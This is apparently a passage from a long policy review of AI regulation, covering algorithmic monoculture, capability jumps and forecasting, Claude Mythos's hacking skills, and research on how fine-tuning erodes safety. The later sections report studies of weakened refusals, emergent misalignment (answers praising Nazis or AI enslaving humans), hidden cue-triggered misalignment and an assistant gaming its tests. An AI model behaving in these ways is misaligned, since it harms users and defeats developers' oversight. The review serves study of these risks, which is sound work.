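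They also simulated hiring with real CVs. If 20 employers each interviewed a randomly chosen quarter of the applicants, fewer than 1 applicant in 100 would get no interview. When each employer ranked the applicants with a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% may include fair rejections. Similarity also had benefits in the simulation. Employers hired the best people when they all used the latest models, whose accuracy made up for their shared errors. Successful applicants were more likely to get the job they wanted when all employers used one model.

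### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that reliance on one algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock. People often compare such reliance to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives, but that comparison leaves out this harm.

In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use human evaluators, the second firm has a new ranking to choose from, and under the paper's assumptions the first choice on a new ranking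 is on average better than the second choice on one already used.

Suppose one of two firms uses the algorithm, and the algorithm is just accurate enough that the other firm would do equally well using it or keeping its human evaluator. A firm that keeps its human evaluator does better if its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So both firms would be better off if both used human evaluators than if both used the algorithm. But if the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, and both will hire worse people on average than they would have without it.

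In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on how bad this can get. With any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. (This Kleinberg is Robert, not Jon, who wrote the earlier paper.) They call the result reassuring, though half is a large loss. The guarantee also requires that the advice be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and there is no limit on the loss if a source of advice is badly biased.

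### One fault, one repair

Raghavan himself now thinks critics have made too much of the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. They add that human recruiters, the usual alternative, aren't fully independent either, because they share prejudices, for example against foreign accents. A single algorithm could also combine the information of many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose better people than the firms did separately, though collecting all that information in one place might cost too much in practice.

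They take one objection more seriously. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a shared platform may stop showing her to anyone, so nobody finds out she was good. Separate systems are more likely to give her another chance.

The point about jobs doesn't apply to the clinic, because the number of wrong doses isn't fixed in the way the number of jobs is, and a second chatbot with different faults could prevent some of them. Hedden and Raghavan's other main argument applies much better: a bias is easier to find and remove when there is only one algorithm. If 1,000 products give toddlers the wrong dose because they share one set of weights, the complaints will show the same pattern, and one correction could help all the products. If each product had a separate fault, each firm would have to find its own.

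Repairing a model centrally is most useful with API access, where the provider can replace the weights for every customer in one evening. With open weights, a contractor that has fine-tuned the model for a clinic has to hear about the corrected version, download it and repeat its own fine-tuning and tests. Central repair also has a risk, because a bad update reaches everyone as quickly as a good one.

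### Electricity and operating systems

Electricity is as general as any technology, and nobody asks a power company to list everything its customers might plug in. Regulators check the supply and the appliances separately. This works because a power company can describe its supply in a few numbers, such as voltage and frequency, and a kettle maker can design for them. A laboratory has no such short specification of its model's medical answers, so the clinic's contractor can't rely on the laboratory's tests the way a kettle maker relies on the voltage.

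An operating system is a closer comparison. Thousands of programs depend on it, its makers can't foresee them all, and a single flaw can expose millions of computers to attack, as happened with the Windows worms. Yet companies release operating systems without a regulator's approval and fix them as people report faults. Anyone who thinks generality alone justifies approval before release has to explain why it doesn't justify it for operating systems.

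The answer depends partly on how faults are repaired. Programmers can usually trace a fault in an operating system to particular lines of code, change those lines and check that the documented functions still work. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the laboratory that built it has no such line to change and would probably have to train the model further. That training can change other answers too, so the laboratory would then need to retest the medical advice it had meant to leave alone.

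## Do capabilities jump unpredictably?

Supporters of early checks worry that a model's test results can go out of date without warning, which is part of what Anderljung and colleagues call the unexpected capabilities problem. "Capabilities jump" can mean that abilities appear suddenly as developers train larger models, that the best models are improving very quickly from year to year, or that a model already in use becomes more capable even though its developer hasn't replaced it. Any of these could be true without the others, and each would call for a different response from a regulator.

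### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores stay close to guessing as models grow, then rise steeply past a certain size. In the GPT-3 family, scores on a test of simple arithmetic stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, gives figures for three-digit addition alone. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

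Experts can also misjudge why a model fails. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using roughly eight times as much training compute.

Wei and colleagues noticed that scoring might explain some of these jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, it hides gradual improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a formula a year later. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. If each token has a chance *p* of being right, and the answer has *L* tokens, the chance that the whole answer is right is about *p* multiplied by itself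 *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. For a ten-token answer, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of right tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The average number of right tokens rises by 3 and then by only 1.5, while the share of perfect answers rises by 11 percentage points and then by 49. Small tests make the contrast look even sharper. Someone who asks the weakest of these models 100 questions has a 91% chance of getting no perfect answers, and may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

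Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens were wrong, and the jump became a fairly steady improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had reported appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model ranked the right option first. The team also deliberately made smoothly improving image classifiers appear to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a classifier labeled every picture in a set correctly.

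This is strong evidence that scoring produced many of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it produced all of them, and they acknowledge that their formula assumes errors in different tokens are independent, which isn't really true.

### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Partial credit can make a large error look small. The survey gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but Schaeffer and colleagues' measure counts this as one small error because only one digit is wrong.

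Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Wei and colleagues found that performance on a few tasks, including translation from French to English, rose sharply even with partial credit. In experiments the survey describes, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and measured the probability each assigned to the right answer. By this measure, performance on two large sets of exam questions still jumped.

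On the other side, the survey reports that Sun and Wang compared 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But averaging over thousands of models will smooth out the jumps if different families of models gain an ability at different sizes. The result is therefore little help in predicting what will happen when one laboratory trains its next model.

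Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits most of these findings. Training starts from random weights, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. The researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on tasks such as counting and addition. Near the size where the ability first appeared, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that hadn't. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on chance.

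*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same kind of luck in Pythia, a family of small language models. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smallest models never learned the pattern, while all ten models with 160 million weights did. Models learned it at different points in training from one run to the next, though larger models tended to learn it earlier.

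These experiments used small models, and no laboratory could afford to train a frontier model 200 times to see whether the pattern holds at that scale. If it does, testing a smaller version can at best estimate the odds that the full-size model has a given ability, so a regulator would still need to test the full-size model.

### Why a smooth trend may not help a regulator

A parent who asks the clinic's chatbot about fever medicine needs the whole answer to be right. If nine tokens are correct but the tenth changes 5 millilitres to 15, the child gets the wrong dose. Similarly, a hacker's program either breaks into a computer or doesn't. For tasks like these, the all-or-nothing score is what matters, and a jump in it changes what people can do with the model even if nothing inside the model changed suddenly.

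A smooth underlying trend could still give a regulator some warning, but a small error in forecasting accuracy per token becomes a large error in forecasting whole answers. If a regulator expects the next model to get each token right 90% of the time and the true figure is 95%, it will predict that 35% of ten-token answers are perfect when 60% are. The effect is larger for longer answers. With 100 tokens, a rise from 95% to 99% per token increases the share of perfect answers from 0.6% to 37%. The regulator also has to know which task to measure, so the trend doesn't help it predict an ability that nobody has thought of.

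Researchers have had mixed success at predicting performance on particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie and colleagues found that more often than not, a model's scale had no predictable relationship to its score. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), they counted as few as 39% of tasks as improving reliably. They used data from existing studies and acknowledge that better methods might produce better predictions. OpenAI reported that it could predict GPT-4's performance using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, but it didn't publish the method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

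How well a model predicts text, the usual overall measure of progress, doesn't determine what it can do. The survey describes two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that Elhady and colleagues trained further in languages including Basque, one on the new language alone and the other with 20% English mixed in. The two became almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work in which prediction and ability did go together as long as the training data stayed the same, but a laboratory that changes its data between models can't count on that.

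Changes in the training data can also cause jumps. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, also in the survey, a model learned almost nothing from a small set of facts when they made up too little of its training data, even after it had seen each fact thousands of times. It began to learn them once their share passed a certain threshold. A developer could cross such a threshold without making the model larger.

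Two methods do better when researchers know which ability they are looking for. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on the relevant task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. According to the survey, the method can make predictions for models up to about four times the scale of those tested. That might be enough to warn of an ability in the next model, but not in one several generations later.

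In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) instead predicts abilities from changes inside the model. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated pattern by watching for a component that attends to the previous token. The component formed first, typically about 15% of the training run before the ability. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for another reason, relying on it alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop, while a rule that combined it with other evidence gave none. The method also requires a known early sign for each ability, and nobody has a list of these signs for the dangers that worry regulators.

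### Forecasts that were too slow

The evidence for rapid progress over time is much clearer. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

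Todd had been more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters thought AI would take until the end of 2026 to complete tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability, but it did so in April.

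The largest forecasting miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

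Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own widely read scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Scores have also risen much faster than the economy has changed, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

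Todd is partly marking his own work, and benchmarks that laboratories compete on may improve faster than less visible skills. Still, the misses are too large and numerous to dismiss, and they could happen without any sudden jump in capabilities. Todd says his own early forecasts missed because progress had sped up after 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He adds that he misread low scores. On the curve these benchmarks tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A regulator who treats a score of 4% as evidence that a danger is far away could make the same mistake.

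### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of one model pulling ahead is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a public release. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

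Companies have reasons to exaggerate how powerful their products are, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of the weakness. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

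The gain in finding weaknesses is less certain. After the launch, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

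The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed a full attack on one of them in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Counting only full attacks can make progress look more sudden than it is, because an attack has many steps, and models that complete more of them each year can still fail at the last one, as in the arithmetic above. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* likewise points to a notable jump two months earlier, with Claude Opus 4.6.

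In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos was on trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but still crossed a threshold beyond which AI hacking became frightening. This seems right, and it fits Epoch AI's figures. A seven-month lead is large, but it continues the existing trend.

Nine weeks after the announcement, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5 at first. Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is limited. On one test of complete cyberattacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Passing questions to a weaker model also works as a safeguard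 only while Anthropic keeps the weights to itself.

### Models that improve after release

A model can also gain abilities without any action by its developer. Williams and colleagues cite figures on post-release enhancements from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper's central measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much more training compute the developer would have needed to get the same improvement.

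To calculate the gain from an enhancement, a researcher measures how well a model does with it, finds how much compute it would take to train an unenhanced model that does equally well, and divides that by the compute used to train the original model. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, though training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

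| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
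| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| An agent that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as much |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took results from other papers, whose authors may have chosen tests that made their methods look good. A calculator improves arithmetic and little else, while extra training compute tends to improve almost everything. The measure is also unreliable when more compute barely helps on a test, because even a small improvement then looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. One of their estimates came to 1.2 million, which they don't believe. The gains also can't be multiplied together, since a second enhancement probably adds less than the first.

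The sample also dates from 2023, and developers now build many of these methods in before release. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 comes with always-on step-by-step reasoning, the ability to use tools, and copies of itself that work in parallel. A customer who asks it to reason step by step will gain little. But Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, and Todd counts better scaffolding among the main drivers of progress since early 2025. It is well established that models improve after release, but the old figures are a poor guide to how much today's models can still gain.

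The simplest enhancement is to try again. By the formula above, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time writes a perfect ten-token answer 11% of the time. In twenty independent attempts, it has a 90% chance of writing at least one perfect answer. Even the model with a 0.1% success rate has a 62% chance in a thousand attempts. The mother with a sick child can't use this method, because she doesn't know which answer is right. A hacker often can, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works. Repeated attempts help most on the tasks where an all-or-nothing test makes a weak model look harmless.

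AlphaCode, a programming model from DeepMind, shows that making more attempts at a problem can make up for using a smaller model. A version with 300 million weights that made a million attempts at each problem did better than a version with 9 billion weights that made a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

### What an approval gate could do about each kind of jump

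An approval gate handles sudden abilities better than the debate over emergence might suggest, because the regulator tests the finished model and doesn't have to predict its abilities from smaller models. If the tests cover exploits, it doesn't matter whether the skill developed gradually or suddenly. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's skills before the public had access and held the model back, and a regulator could have required the same. Predictions matter more for deciding whether to train a model, or whether to use it inside the company.

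The regulator would have to test the right version, though. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, but the version partners received in April was much stronger. Approval based on the early version would have missed most of the model's lead over GPT-5.5. Testing before approval would also miss any ability that nobody thought to test for, however gradually it developed.

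The evidence is strongest for rapid progress, but checking models one at a time does little to slow it. The regulator's tests would also become too easy, so the regulator would have to keep commissioning harder ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored so close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them that the results couldn't show the difference between the two models. If the regulator approved a model as unremarkable in spring, a criminal might easily surpass it with another model by winter.

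Improvement after release is the hardest problem for a gate. Like Williams and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues would leave a safety margin for later enhancements. Their example is a rule Anthropic adopted in 2023, which counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of attempts. Under that rule, the model with an 11% success rate would be flagged but the one with a 0.1% rate would not, even though someone with an automatic check and a thousand attempts would probably succeed. A stricter margin would flag that model too, along with many that nobody could use to cause harm. The provider can also limit the number of attempts made through an API, but not attempts by people who have downloaded the weights.

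## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

A safety test covers only the weights that were tested. When the clinic's contractor fine-tunes the laboratory's model, it creates new weights that nobody has tested. The contractor may use only correct answers from nurses and have no wish to change what the model refuses to do, but in many experiments models lost some of their refusals anyway. In others, they began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to the new training, and in a few, almost nothing changed.

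### How a model learns to refuse

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, including text about poisons and fraud. The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, mostly by the two methods that *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) calls the most common. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, and the good response to a dangerous request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

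Neither method reliably removes knowledge from the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research describing fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A model that refuses to answer questions about a poison may still contain all the facts about it.

Later training can weaken a model's refusals because standard fine-tuning rewards only the answers in the new dataset and includes no penalty for losing an old refusal. If the nurses' examples all answer the patient's question, every step of training favours answering. Qi and colleagues suggest that refusals may weaken because the network forgets an earlier skill as it learns a new one, or because training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness.

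### Ordinary data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use and had GPT-4 score each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on harmless public datasets.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
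|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions, first set | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions, second set | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions, first set | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions, second set | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Instructions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

Most responses still avoided the worst score. Safeguards weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, so a short test that left those subjects out could miss the damage. People can also remove a model's safeguards deliberately.

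Both models are old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after training on medical exam questions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which just 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. Research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) suggests that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage. Ordinary training data could easily include such formats, for example in a nurse's bulleted advice on when to see a doctor.

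A downstream developer may not notice any of this. *SPQR* (2025) calls the loss "silent" because output quality often held steady or improved while harmful behaviour returned. The clinic's contractor would see better answers about rashes and might reasonably conclude that the training had gone well.

### Medical models that pass one test and fail another

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with 1,100 risky medical questions on subjects such as drug interactions, deliberate overdose and covert poisoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe content in 1.6% of its answers, while UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, did so in 61.2%. A different medical version did so in only 4.8%, so medical training doesn't have to destroy a model's safeguards.

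The comparison can't show exactly why UltraMedical was less safe, because its makers may have changed more than the subject of the training data. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models meant to direct robots that look after patients. In that test, UltraMedical was instead consistently safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit.

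A regulator who relied on only one of these tests would have misjudged UltraMedical's safety for some uses. A model's safety on one kind of request is weak evidence of its safety on another, even when the weights are the same.

### When one bad habit spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the data contained a security flaw, with no warning about it. As the researchers expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

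Betley and colleagues asked a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Unexpectedly, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what people want from such a model. Some praised Nazi ideology, offered harmful advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

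In control experiments, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This suggests that the apparent intention behind an answer matters as well as its content, since hiding a flaw in a customer's program is malicious but giving a teacher a flawed example is not.

Other teams produced the effect in up to 40% of answers by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They deliberately filled their datasets with this advice. A clinic's dataset with a few mistakes among thousands of correct answers from nurses would push a model much less in that direction.

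The model trained on insecure code still usually refused openly harmful requests. A contractor that retested only refusals could therefore pass a model that had started giving dangerous advice to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

### Competing explanations

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns, then compared the patterns before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. On this account, pre-training teaches the model to imitate many sorts of character. Fine-tuning on bad code strengthens one of the unpleasant ones, which then appears in answers on other subjects.

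Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual patterns made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate of such answers almost back to normal. This is better evidence than a correlation because intervening on the patterns changed behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

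Another explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that training makes a model broadly bad because this is easier to learn than being bad at only one task. Both explanations may be right, since a villainous character already in the model would make being broadly bad easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning can help predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. If that result holds up, a laboratory might be able to warn customers which subjects are most at risk.

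### How common is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reversed the damage. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for differences in response length.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, offer the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the model had used up:

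shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the rate would have risen by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, a shift of 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 is the worst possible result.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift, so the bad answers caused the change, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself. This is consistent with the earlier results on harmless data, which measured refusals of harmful requests in other models after different training.

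The results at both ends of the ranking are somewhat uncertain. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been plain error. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the researchers' adapter left part of it untouched, which may explain why it hardly changed. The researchers also trained each combination only once. Model size didn't predict how much a model would shift. Betley and colleagues had found the effect strongest in the most capable models, but here two of the newest models had the smallest shifts.

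The wide range makes it hard to write one rule for all models. The usual test, a set of eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced, can also miss changes in a model's behavior. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on a dataset of wrong mathematics also produced a score of zero, but shifted deception by 0.31.

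### Faults that appear only with the right cue

Good training data, whether mixed with the bad or added afterwards, can hide emergent misalignment without removing it, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Both methods can seem to work. Betley and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. Wang and colleagues also found that further training on a few hundred good examples restored a misaligned model.

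Researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the researchers added an instruction to lay out the answers like code, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data. Training on up to 10,000 good examples after the bad ones didn't remove this hidden misalignment either.

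In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make bad data more effective. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When it was also trained on 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, it answered 72% of questions from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

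Their explanation is easier to follow with two numbers. Let *a* be how strongly the model connects German with the task of continuing lists, and *b* how strongly it connects German with Michael. In the first dataset the task and the name always appear together, so training only fixes their sum, *a* + *b* = 1. Training tends to raise *a* rather than *b*, so *b* stays at about 0 and the model answers Michael in English when he asks about something else. The added lists contain the task without Michael and come from a model that wasn't told to use German, so training on them pushes *a* towards 0. To keep the sum at 1, *b* must then be about 1, so Michael's name alone is enough to make the model use German.

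The same thing happened with misbehaviour, though the effect was smaller. The researchers used examples in which an assistant games the test it is supposed to pass, each with an instruction that only passing mattered. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When ordinary answers made up four-fifths of the dataset, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under a normal instruction didn't change.

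The experiments were artificial and used small models, and the effect appeared only with a minimum number of bad examples. Nobody has shown that a clinic's data would do this by accident. But the result is a problem for anyone who checks datasets one at a time, because two that look safe separately may be unsafe together.

### How well the defences work

O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pre-training data for several models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tests. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge.

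This is the strongest result in defence of open weights, but it has clear limits. The models were small, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model can still use a dangerous document if someone gives it one. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, though they think good data for such an attack would be expensive to collect. Filtering does not seem to prevent bad tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as abusive language. A laboratory also could not filter out everything about overdoses without making its model useless to the clinic.

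A developer can instead give a finished model extra training meant to make its safeguards harder to undo. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. It worked about as well as filtering the training data as long as nobody changed the weights, and it could also stop a model from using dangerous documents, which filtering couldn't. But it quickly failed under harmless fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer have consistently undone existing methods of this kind.

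Protecting safeguards during fine-tuning looks more promising for honest firms. *RefusalGuard* is designed to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals while the model learns a new task, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness. A simpler option is to mix refusal examples into the new data. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, adding 500 examples to one harmless dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%. That was still far above the original model's 5.5%, and adding 1,000 worked no better. Both methods depend on the downstream developer choosing to use them.

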